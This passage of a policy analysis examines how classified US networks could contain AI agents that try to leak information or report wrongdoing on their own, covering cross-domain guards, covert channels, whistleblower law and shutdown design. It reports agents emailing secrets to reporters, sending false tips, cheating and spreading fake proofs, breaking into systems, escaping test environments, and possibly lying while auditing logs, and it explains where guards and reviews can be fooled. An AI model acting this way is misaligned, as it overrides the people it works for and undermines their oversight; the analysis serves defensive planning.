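Lampson divided the possible leaks into three categories: storage that someone else can read, outputs the program is supposed to produce, and "covert channels", which nobody intended to carry information. He thought designers could block covert channels in principle, but that this might take a lot of resources. Limiting how much information the channels could carry would take fewer. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) similarly warns that a cross-domain solution handling complex data is unlikely to eliminate the risk of a leak and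 can only reduce the capacity of hidden channels. A short message is therefore harder to block than a bulk transfer.

Covert channels are probably a minor concern for an agent that wants to alert the press, because a reporter who has never heard of the agent would not be looking for a hidden signal. They matter more if a foreign service has influenced the agent and is waiting for a reply.

### Access solutions, transfer solutions and one-way devices

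A cross-domain solution blocks everything by default and allows only a few services, such as email and file transfer. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (Adam, 2024), a briefing from the Pentagon's research and engineering office, contrasts this with a firewall, which closes connections that are normally open.

An **access solution** lets one computer show desktops from several networks. The user's keyboard and mouse signals go down to the less classified network and pictures of its screen come back up, but no files cross. According to Adam, this is the most widely deployed type. It is designed for a human user, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that users may enter information in the wrong network, by accident or on purpose, because both appear on the same monitor. An agent that operates a desktop could do the same, so an agency would be wise to give it access to only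 one of the networks.

A **transfer solution** moves files or messages between networks, with a guard to filter them on the way. For two-way systems, the Australian guidance recommends physically separate paths for traffic going up and down, because incoming files might contain malware and outgoing files might contain secrets.

A **one-way device**, or data diode, is hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. If a Secret network's only outside connection were a diode carrying news and software updates upward, an agent on that network could read the news but couldn't send anything out. This protects better than any filter because it doesn't depend on judging the content. A diode that carries data down to a less classified network doesn't protect secrets by itself and has to be combined with filters. Under the department's security requirements, as republished by STIG Viewer (2015),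 hardware that enforces the direction of flow is preferred in high-risk settings but not mandatory.

Adam also lists **multilevel systems**, which store data of several classifications together and use labels to control who can see each item. These are hard to build. Britain's Royal Air Force spent ten years and £500 million on a logistics system for both routine supplies and Secret items such as nuclear bombs. After the Cold War, classification rules eased and nearly all the remaining Secret information turned out to be static. To save money, the air force stored it on a CD locked in a safe, according to Anderson and colleagues.

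An agent that reads from several networks at once resembles a multilevel system, but a language model has no dependable way to keep information at different classification levels separate in the text it writes. Running a separate agent on each network avoids this problem, but no single agent can then combine information from all the networks.

### One message from Secret to unclassified

Suppose the readiness agent is on SIPRNet this time and tries to send a reporter the same three sentences accusing a unit's commander of false reporting. A typical transfer solution would handle the message in these steps, though the details vary:

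1. The agent submits the message. The guard accepts items only from approved accounts, including software accounts, and delivers them only to approved destinations. The message would stop here if the agency had not authorized the agent to use the guard, or if the guard could not deliver to outside addresses.
2. The guard performs a **protocol break**. It ends the connection from the Secret side, takes out the data and starts a separate connection on the other side. The agent therefore never has a live session with an outside website and can't fill in a newspaper's tip form. An email could still continue, because the guard can pass it on as a separate item.
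3. The guard checks the format against a description of what it expects. A connection that carries only maintenance orders in fixed fields would reject a letter. A connection built for email would accept one.
4. The guard checks the label. If the message carries a Secret label, the guard blocks it. If the label is "unclassified", the message passes this check whether or not the label is right.
5. Content filters apply data-loss prevention methods, most of which would probably miss three newly written sentences.
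6. Where the policy requires it, a person reviews the message. The reviewer would probably reject an accusation addressed to a reporter.
7. The guard sends an approved message to the unclassified network and records the transfer. That network's own limits on outgoing mail then apply.

The first check is the most dependable for an agent that doesn't need to send anything down. It requires no judgment about the text, and a flaw in the model can't change it. The format check is nearly as good on a connection that carries only fixed messages. Both checks weaken as an agency adds destinations and file types. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that the risk of leaks grows with the complexity of the data and recommends limiting the types of data allowed.

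The label check is more fragile because it relies on whoever chose the label. The Department of Defense's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015) requires anything that moves between networks to be marked correctly, but if the agent labels its own messages, the check relies on the agent it is supposed to screen. It would be safer for the network to label everything Secret by default and require a person to approve any lower marking.

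Human review is probably the best protection on a connection that accepts ordinary prose. The department calls it "reliable human review" and defines it as having someone who knows the subject check information going from high to low. Under the technical requirements republished by STIG Viewer (2014), the system must also show the item as the original application would display it and wait for the reviewer's answer before acting.

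The word "reliable" may overstate how well human reviewers perform. The Australian Signals Directorate says that people are unreliable at finding hidden content without technical help, and that they get worse as items become longer or more frequent. The agent's accusation is short and plain, so hidden content is not the difficulty. Review is more likely to fail because the reviewer is asked only whether the text is classified. The accusation might be unclassified, and a reviewer who answered that question correctly would release it. The reviewer should also see who wrote the message and who will receive it, and have authority to reject it because of either.

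Reviewing outgoing messages also takes staff time. If reviewers can't keep up, fixed-format updates are the best candidates for exemption, because they leave little room for an unexpected letter.

A blocked message can also be useful evidence. The Australian guidance recommends recording the guard's decisions and comparing them with other security events. If the guard blocks an agent's message to a reporter, the agency learns, before any information gets out, of a problem that may affect every copy of the model. But if the guard logs the rejection only as a "format error", the agency may not notice that the message was meant for a reporter.

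### The NSA's role and Raise the Bar

The NSA sets the US security requirements for cross-domain solutions through its National Cross Domain Strategy and Management Office. Adam's briefing dates the office's formal creation to February 15, 2019, though it had been operating since 2017. A 2022 presidential memorandum, National Security Memorandum 8, made it the principal adviser to agencies on cross-domain systems and put it in charge of the government's testing program. The memorandum also required defense and intelligence agencies to inventory their cross-domain solutions, according to Federal News Network's *Defense, intel agencies look to “raise the bar” on cybersecurity*. An agency needs such an inventory to know where an AI agent's messages could go.

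NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* page describes Raise the Bar, the office's strategy for improving how developers design, build, assess and use cross-domain solutions. Its requirements apply to every solution that protects US classified information and to those sold for export. The office updates them each year to address new threats, technologies and flaws. The detailed documents are on government networks, so outsiders can't check whether the current version mentions AI agents.

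The public documents do explain how a guard gets approval:

1. An agency establishes that it needs to move data between networks and looks for an existing product on the NSA office's approved list.
2. If the product is new or modified, specialists test it in a laboratory. Penetration testers examine its source code and try to defeat its protections.
3. The agency installs the product, and testers assess it again at the site.
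4. Defense Department officials decide whether to accept the remaining risk and authorize the connection.
5. The agency patches and monitors the system, and officials reconsider the authorization every year.

Building a new cross-domain solution takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars, according to Adam. Under the 2015 policy, a product that isn't on the list needs a letter of exception. If anyone finds a system operating without approval, the chain of command must hear about it immediately and decide whether to disconnect it.

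The Air Force Research Laboratory's *X-ARBITOR* fact sheet describes a guard built to meet these requirements. The guard can connect up to 22 networks and applies a separate filtering policy to each data flow. It takes apart files that contain other files, sends each part through the required filters, and uses cryptography to ensure that no item skips one. It also supports human review.

This testing gives good reason to believe that a guard will apply its rules, but much less reason to believe that the rules suit an agent. If an agency has approved a flow of unclassified email from SIPRNet and an agent may use it, even a perfectly built guard could deliver the agent's letter. Someone would have to reconsider the policy for that flow when agents begin to use it, even if the guard has not changed. The Australian Signals Directorate makes the general point that accepting the risk of one use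 does not justify another.

Cloud computing makes that review more urgent. A U.S. Army policy memo (2025) covers cross-domain transfer as a service that commercial cloud companies offer to government customers, including transfers from more classified networks to less classified ones. Many agents will also run in those clouds. An agency could therefore have an agent and a transfer service in the same environment, and the agent's permissions would determine whether it could submit anything for transfer.

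### Recipients still within reach

A guard at the edge of SIPRNet does not screen emails and shared files that stay on SIPRNet. Some of the people who could read them work for other agencies, and the department's cross-domain policy also covers connections to systems run by state governments, contractors and international partners. A message to a cleared person who has no need for the information would still be an unauthorized disclosure, though it would probably do less damage than a newspaper article. An AI agent may also be able to contact an inspector general who has an account on the network.

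Coalition networks are the most direct route to a foreign recipient. The United States shares some Secret networks with allies, including a family called CENTRIXS. Release markings show which information may go there:

- **NOFORN** means "not releasable to foreign nationals". No foreign officer may receive the information, whatever clearance their own government has given them.
- **REL TO** lists the countries that may receive it. A document marked "SECRET//REL TO USA, GBR" may go to a suitably cleared British officer who needs it, but not to a Canadian one.

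Adam's briefing treats SIPRNet and the releasable Secret networks as separate security domains, because a domain depends on release markings as well as classification. The Bell-LaPadula model can represent this by making NOFORN a category. The label (Secret, {NOFORN}) dominates (Secret, {}), so moving a NOFORN file to a coalition network is a write-down even though both networks are Secret.

A guard between the two networks can block a file marked NOFORN, but it is less reliable when an agent summarizes ten releasable reports and one NOFORN report. The summary should be NOFORN if it contains any of the restricted information, but the guard would pass it if the agent had marked it releasable. On the coalition network, there may be no guard between the agent and a partner's officer. An agent looking for the right specialist could email a foreign officer by mistake, even if it had found no wrongdoing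 to report.

From SIPRNet, the possible recipients compare as follows:

| Recipient | Electronic route | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Guard to an unclassified network, then outside email | The guard, then limits on outgoing mail |
| Regulator with no Secret account | Same as a newspaper | Same as a newspaper |
| Cleared employee of another agency | Secret email or a shared folder | Limits on the agent's recipients and folders |
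| Allied officer on a coalition network | Guard between the two Secret networks | Release markings and content checks |
| Hostile intelligence service | No approved route | The guard, and controls on people and equipment |

The agency therefore still needs a recipient allowlist on a classified network, even though the newspaper is much harder to reach from there. It also has to account for the receiving network's own connections. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a spill may spread further if one of them leads to a less trusted network.

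The remaining way for information to cross between networks is through people. Defense Department rules allow only designated personnel to move data between networks on removable media, with approval from a senior official. Those rules can't control what an officer remembers after reading an agent's answer. In the Atlas scenario, the technical blocks held, but a junior researcher passed the information on. The Australian guidance lists "malicious or deceived insiders" among the threats to a cross-domain system, and an employee whom an agent had persuaded with false or one-sided evidence could count as deceived.

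### The developer's loss of visibility

An AI company that runs its own cloud service can scan conversations for misuse, block a dangerous request and replace a faulty model. It loses most of these abilities when its model runs on an air-gapped network. Transcripts from a Secret network may be Secret, so sending them to the developer for analysis would move data from a higher classification level to a lower one. If agents began writing to outsiders, the company might find out only when the agency or one of the company's cleared employees reported it.

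The loss of the developer's view is easy to exaggerate, since developers have missed serious problems on systems they could see. Anthropic took ten weeks to notice a false tip its model sent to the Philadelphia police. The developer's main advantage is scale. Anthropic's review of hacking tests found break-ins in roughly one run out of 23,500. If a model misbehaved at that rate, an agency with 5,000 independent runs would have only about a 19% chance of seeing it even once, while a developer with several million runs would probably see it more than a hundred times.

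Updates are also slower. When an agency moves a new model version from low to high, it has to check the model for malware, test it and approve it, even though the transfer does not threaten secrecy in the same way as an outgoing message. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that routine maintenance and patching can themselves compromise an air-gapped network. Switching developers takes longer still. Vincent described the move away from Anthropic's models on classified networks as fast-tracked, but it was still unfinished in September 2026. An emergency switch might go faster, since that move followed a contract dispute rather than the discovery of a flaw, but an agency should plan to do without a model while it waits.

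OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* states that deployment under the 2026 agreement is limited to the cloud and that cleared OpenAI personnel remain "in the loop". It also states that OpenAI's safety stack (its set of technical safeguards) stays in use and that the company keeps full discretion over it. By contrast, OpenAI says, other developers reduced their safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies.

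This is OpenAI's own defense of a criticized contract, but the arrangement is a sensible response to the loss of visibility. Unlike a usage policy, a safeguard running on the classified side can stop a tool call. Cleared staff could investigate a failure without moving the transcripts off the network. How useful these staff are depends on whether they can read the agent's logs, pause it, and give colleagues outside enough information to fix the model. A few people can't read every session, so they would need automated monitoring inside the classified environment. They would also become insiders, with access to both the government's secrets and the model's controls.

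In February 2026, The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*, citing Reuters, reported that the Pentagon wanted models at every classification level without the companies' usual limits on use. At that time, Claude was available on classified networks only through third-party providers, which put another organization between the developer and the users.

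Limiting how agents are used and monitoring what they do are separate issues, although the dispute can make them look like one. A government could reject a company's rule about weapons and still want the company's help detecting an agent that emails a foreign official. Contracts could separate the two issues by giving the government control over lawful uses and requiring the developer to support incident investigations and urgent repairs.

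Some arrangements may not be public. In August, after several incidents in which models escaped their test environments, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures. Lawmakers criticized the administration's approach as "ad-hoc".

Another plan could further separate developers from their models. The Pentagon has discussed letting companies train models on classified data, which models could previously read but not learn from, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which cites MIT Technology Review. Training would take place in accredited data centers on a copy of the model, and company staff would see the data only in rare cases and with a clearance.

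A model trained on Secret files could reproduce parts of them, so by the logic of "no write down" the trained copy would have to stay on the Secret side. The developer could no longer take that copy back to its laboratory, and test results from the commercial version would apply less and less to the copy the military was using. Someone with a clearance would have to repeat the tests for leaking and unilateral reporting on the classified copy after each round of training.

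## Official reporting channels and the response to an alert

A cleared employee can lawfully report a crime even when the evidence is Secret. The Defense Department's inspector general takes such reports on SIPRNet and JWICS, so an agent on either network could write to that office without sending its message through a cross-domain guard. US whistleblower law sets deadlines and protections for reports by employees and contractors, but none for reports by software.

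### How a cleared person reports wrongdoing

Inspectors general investigate fraud, waste and abuse in their own agencies. Under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, employees of intelligence agencies and their contractors can take a classified complaint to Congress through an inspector general. The complaint must involve an "urgent concern", which includes a serious violation of law in an intelligence activity, a false statement to Congress, and reprisal for an earlier report, but not a disagreement about policy.

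Suppose an analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA) learns that her office is running an unlawful program. The U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to Inspectors General of the intelligence community* lays out the steps:

1. She takes the complaint to the NSA's inspector general, who has 7 days to pass it to the Defense Department's inspector general.
2. The department's inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible, and then sends it to the head of the department.
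3. The head of the department has 7 days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees.
4. If the inspector general doesn't find the complaint credible, or passes it on inaccurately, she may contact the committees herself. She must first give notice through the inspector general and follow the department's directions for protecting classified material.

A 2019 complaint about President Trump exposed a weakness in this process. The acting director of national intelligence did not forward it, and the Justice Department advised that it was not an urgent concern. Congress later gave inspectors general sole authority to decide whether a complaint is an urgent concern, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (2024).

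Despite its name, the 1998 act did not protect anyone from reprisal. That protection came with Presidential Policy Directive 19, the White House's *Protecting Whistleblowers with Access to Classified Information* (2012). It forbids officials from firing or demoting an employee, or removing their clearance, for making a "protected disclosure" to a supervisor, an inspector general or the director of national intelligence. A 2014 law added the intelligence committees and their members to the list of recipients. The directive did not mention contractors, and Snowden, who was one, said the official channels offered him no protection. Congress gave contractors specific protection in 2018. The Congressional Research Service notes that none of these rules protects someone who gives classified information to the media or a foreign government.

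Employees who don't trust the channel may stay silent or go outside it. *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence* (Newhouse, 2025) reported that good-government groups and lawmakers from both parties expected that Trump administration moves would discourage whistleblowing.

### Whether the rules cover an agent

The 1998 act and the 2012 directive both cover reports by an "employee". ODNI's *What Are My IC Protections?* explains that protections differ for civilian employees, contractors and military personnel, and an AI agent is none of these. The directive's remedies, such as back pay and reinstatement, would also be meaningless for software.

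The rules on who may submit a complaint are broader. The DoD Inspector General's *DoD Hotline* page states that "anyone" may file, and the same office's *Read Before Filing* allows anonymous complaints. The inspector general for the intelligence community may accept information from "any person". Even if an agent is not a person, these texts do not direct an inspector general to discard a true tip because software wrote it. But an agent's message would not start the 14-day clock, and nobody would have a duty to respond.

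Even a message to an inspector general could be an unauthorized disclosure if it described a special access program that the recipient was not approved to know about.

The agent's concern would fit existing law best if an employee adopted it. The agent tells the officer using it, she examines the evidence, and if she reasonably believes it shows a violation, she files the complaint herself. The directive then protects her because the disclosure is hers. If the agent instead sends the complaint from her account without telling her, she could face retaliation for an accusation that is recorded as hers but that she never made.

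Whistleblower protections are less clear for an employee who deliberately sets up an agent to report fraud automatically. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) raises this question about the European Union's whistleblower directive, which protects people who report but may not protect people who delegate the reporting. The US directive is similarly unclear because it protects a disclosure "by the employee".

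### A message that crosses no guard

Suppose the readiness agent, working on SIPRNet, finds signs that a commander has reported broken vehicles as ready and emails the evidence to the hotline. The DoD Inspector General's *Classified Complaints* page directs people with Secret complaints to a SIPRNet website or email address, and people with Top Secret complaints to the equivalents on JWICS.

Neither the guard nor an alert for messages to journalists would catch this email, and Secret markings are normal on a Secret network. A recipient allowlist would block the email only if the agency had left the hotline off the list, so the agency has to decide whether to include the hotline.

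Blocking agents' reports keeps unreliable agents from accusing people, but it could also hide evidence of a real crime. A blanket block could also stop a lawful complaint that an employee had asked an agent to help her write and send. An agency that blocks agents' reports would need to make sure its staff could still reach the inspector general without interference.

Delivering all messages preserves the evidence but could overwhelm the office that receives them. If agents ran 5 million sessions a day and one in 100,000 produced a mistaken report, the hotline would get 50 mistaken reports a day. Investigators would then have less time for complaints from people.

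**Holding** the message for a named reviewer takes more work to set up, but it seems the best of the three options. The reviewer would need the right clearances, access to the agent's logs, and independence from the office the agent accused. Someone on the inspector general's staff would be more independent than the agent's user or an officer in the same command. The review should also have a deadline, because a message held indefinitely is blocked in practice. The 14 days that the law allows for an employee's complaint would be a reasonable starting point.

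### Whether agents should have their own channel

One position is that an agent should raise concerns only with its user or operator and decline to continue if they don't resolve the problem. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly take this approach in their rules for their models. The main argument for it is that agents misread situations. An agent may see a lawful secret operation but not the document that authorizes it, and a foreign service could plant false evidence to get an honest officer investigated.

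Recent evidence suggests that models can be gullible when they judge wrongdoing. METR used models similar to OpenAI's rogue agents to analyze the Hugging Face break-in. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said the agents' own reasoning often swayed the analysis, which he called "very credulous", according to *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* in The Indian Express.

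The weakness of this position is that the user may be the person committing the crime. Telling him would let him close the session and ask another agent to do the work, and the agency would then lose a report that might have been true.

Slavkovik and colleagues argue that agents sometimes have a duty to escalate evidence of severe wrongdoing, but that they should do so through a formal channel, not by "random snitching" or "freestyle-emails" to authorities or social media. They also criticize the research behind WhistleBench for treating whistleblowing as little more than sending information across a boundary. They want rules for machines to draw on the decades of debate about when breaking a duty of secrecy is justified.

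Their proposed ladder has three levels: internal compliance, an independent auditor and a regulator. An agent starts at the first level unless the matter is urgent. An institution, which could be a person or another system, then decides whether a message counts as protected whistleblowing. To qualify, the message has to meet all of these conditions:

- It breaks a secrecy rule and goes through an authorized reporting channel.
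- It accuses the organization that made or deployed the agent.
- The agent had privileged access to the information.
- The claim is coherent, and reliable evidence does not contradict it.
- The agent used the right level of the ladder.

If a message qualifies, the institution replaces the agent's identity with a pseudonym, restricts access to the evidence and opens an investigation. If the message breaks secrecy and goes through a reporting channel but fails another condition, the institution treats it as an unauthorized disclosure.

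This scheme is a sketch in a five-page position paper, and a government would have to fill several gaps. The test for contradictions would miss planted evidence that was carefully forged to be coherent. The ladder lets a complaint move up if internal compliance fails to act in time, but the formal rule is unclear about whether the agent may move it. The scheme also treats reports about an agent's user as a separate privacy problem, but on a government network the officer giving the agent its tasks may be the most likely subject of a report.

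The ladder resembles the existing path for employees, which runs from a supervisor to an inspector general and then to Congress. An agency could let AI agents take only the first step and leave the rest to people. This would address much of the concern about unreliable judgment, because a person would decide where an agent's allegation went.

Two recent cases give different impressions of how much agents would use such a channel. In a Google DeepMind study, 100 agents worked on mathematics problems, and one found a way to cheat. The cheating spread, and within 27 minutes the group had falsely "solved" 34 hard problems. But about a quarter of the agents objected, checked the fake proofs and complained to the organizers. Cadena 3's *Lanzan líneas de contacto para que agentes de IA informen* reports that when this failed, some alerted people through a tool for reporting software bugs. A proper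 channel could have sent those complaints to someone expecting them.

In the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, only five or six agents out of thousands considered reporting the others, and none did. An agency therefore shouldn't rely on a reporting channel to detect misconduct by agents. Its main value would be to give an agent already inclined to report a safer place to do so.

A channel could also produce many more reports. Most models in SurveilBench reported far more often when instructed to. Nobody has established whether permitting reports without asking for them would have a smaller effect. An agency should test this before it connects the channel to an inspector general's office.

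### After a confirmed attempt

Suppose the readiness agent tries to email a Secret assessment to a reporter, the guard blocks it, and an analyst confirms that the attempt was real. The agency would need to do roughly the following:

1. **Stop the agent.** An administrator halts its tool calls without deleting the session, which may contain evidence.
2. **Revoke its credentials.** This includes any access it received from a user or passed to another agent. If it sent out a password, as the agent on NIPRNet reportedly did, the agency has to change the password as well.
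3. **Preserve the logs.** Investigators need the prompts, tool calls, outputs, network records and exact model version. The office that the agent accused should not control the only copy.
4. **Contain any spill.** The guard stopped this email, but the agent may have put the same text in a shared folder or sent it to another agent. Security staff have to find and isolate those copies.
5. **Check other agents running the same model.** Staff search their logs for similar attempts and rerun the situation in a test environment, while limiting the agents' outside access.
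6. **Examine the allegation.** Someone independent looks into whether the commander really did falsify the readiness figures.

The last step is easy to forget because the agent's attempt may look like a malfunction, but the allegation may be true even if the agent chose the wrong recipient. The hotline's list of matters to report by secure means also includes unauthorized disclosures, so one office could receive both the allegation and a complaint about how the agent made it. Separate investigators should probably handle the two, so that a conclusion about the agent doesn't decide the case against the commander.

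Searching the logs may require AI. Around 1,200 agents took part in the cheating that led to the Hugging Face attack, and METR's three-person team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read their records. The team called a manual analysis "completely infeasible" in the time available. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the team noticed no specific cases of the model lying in its analysis but was not confident it would have detected any. An agency could reduce the risk of false analysis by using a different model for the search and having people check a sample of the records it did not flag.

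The developer may also have to help investigate. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models and analyze their training data after serious incidents. They would try to determine whether the agent deceived anyone, whether copies colluded and whether training caused the behavior. OpenAI invited METR to investigate but set the terms and limited its review to the week of the attack, although OpenAI's agents had been active for two months. A government contract could secure broader access before an incident occurs.

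Suspending an employee takes longer than stopping an agent, and the employee has rights that an agent doesn't. Under the 2012 directive, she can challenge the loss of her clearance as a reprisal. After the agency's own review, she can ask for a panel of three inspectors general, which has 180 days to finish if it takes the case. An agency can stop an agent in seconds without a hearing. That is usually an advantage, but a commander with control over an agent could also shut it down because it had found something embarrassing. The agent's account may then survive only in its logs, whereas a suspended employee could still testify.

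### Who is responsible

The most natural owner of each task under existing arrangements is as follows, along with the question that an agency would still have to settle:

| Task | Natural owner | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the agent | The system's administrators | Whether the user, the insider-threat hub or the developer may also stop it |
| Containing a spill | The security office | Who traces text that passed between agents |
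| Investigating the agent | The insider-threat hub | Whether rules written for persons apply |
| Checking other copies | The system's owner and the developer | Who leads, and who gets access to the model |
| Investigating the allegation | The inspector general | Whether an agent's message can open a case |

Pistillo and colleagues call for a program that defines which behaviors disqualify a model from access and sets protocols for containing the model, revoking its authority and conducting a formal review. Their proposal does not cover how to handle an agent's allegation, so an agency that adopted it could remove the agent without ever finding out whether the allegation was true.

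Contractors have a clearer duty to report some incidents to the government. According to IBTimes UK, the 72-hour rule applies when a cyber incident affects a covered system, covered defense information or a contractor's ability to provide critical operational support. An agent that sent CUI to a website could well meet that test, but someone first has to recognize the event as an incident. In the NIPRNet case, the sources claimed that Accenture employees did not treat the discovery as severe or urgent, according to TechRadar. Accenture says the allegations are without merit.

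After METR's report, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam said that it was still voluntary for AI companies to disclose such incidents. An agency that wants to hear when a model it uses fails elsewhere would be wise to require disclosure by contract.

### Automatic shutdown

At a GDIT event covered by MeriTalk, Nitin Pillai of the security company Appgate said that manual responses may be too slow and that agencies can't quickly disable compromised agents. Appgate is developing an automatic kill switch that would quarantine an agent when its behavior departs from normal. The company has a commercial interest in this argument, but slow responses are a real problem.

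The harm from a false alarm depends on the agent's job. If an agent that summarizes maintenance reports stops for ten minutes, an officer waits for her summary. The Pentagon's Agent Network project is developing agents for battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to carrying out strikes, according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026). Stopping one of these agents in the middle of an operation could lead to deaths.

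A simple calculation shows the tradeoff. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is real, *L* the loss that a shutdown would prevent, and *C* the cost of stopping an innocent agent. An automatic shutdown is worthwhile on average if:

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*

If 9% of alerts are real, an automatic shutdown is justified only when the harm it prevents in a real case is at least about ten times the harm a false stop causes. If only one alert in a thousand is real, the ratio has to be about a thousand. An automatic shutdown could easily meet the tenfold threshold for an office agent with access to Secret files. It would be much harder to justify for an agent helping to defend a ship, unless the detector was very accurate.

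MeriTalk reports that organizations could keep a person in charge of shutdowns for mission-critical systems. This avoids some false stops but brings back the delay the kill switch was meant to remove.

A better compromise is a narrower automatic response. A disclosure needs an outgoing message, so the system could hold that message and suspend the agent's access to new recipients while the rest of its work continues. A person would then decide whether to stop the agent completely. A battle-management agent could keep messaging units already on its allowlist, while messages to anyone else would wait. This would not stop an agent from sending false or harmful orders to approved units, a danger that needs its own controls.

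Stopping every copy of a model is a much bigger decision than stopping one. If one alert could do it automatically, a false alarm might disable a whole command, and an enemy would have a strong incentive to cause one. It would be safer to restrict outside messages from all copies at once and require a senior official to order a full shutdown. Units would also have to practice working without their agents, or the official might hesitate to give the order even when the alert was real.

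Some planned military agents would be difficult to stop or investigate. Through its ECHOTRIBBLE project, Army Cyber Command seeks agents that attack enemy networks, "operate with minimal human oversight", report back as little as possible and destroy themselves afterward. Help Net Security notes that it is not known whether a working tool exists. Limited reporting may keep an enemy from discovering such an agent, but it would leave the Army with few records if the agent contacted the wrong party.

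The proposed AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would create a framework for independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models, according to The Indian Express. Each agency would still have to decide who may stop an agent in the middle of a mission and how much evidence that requires.
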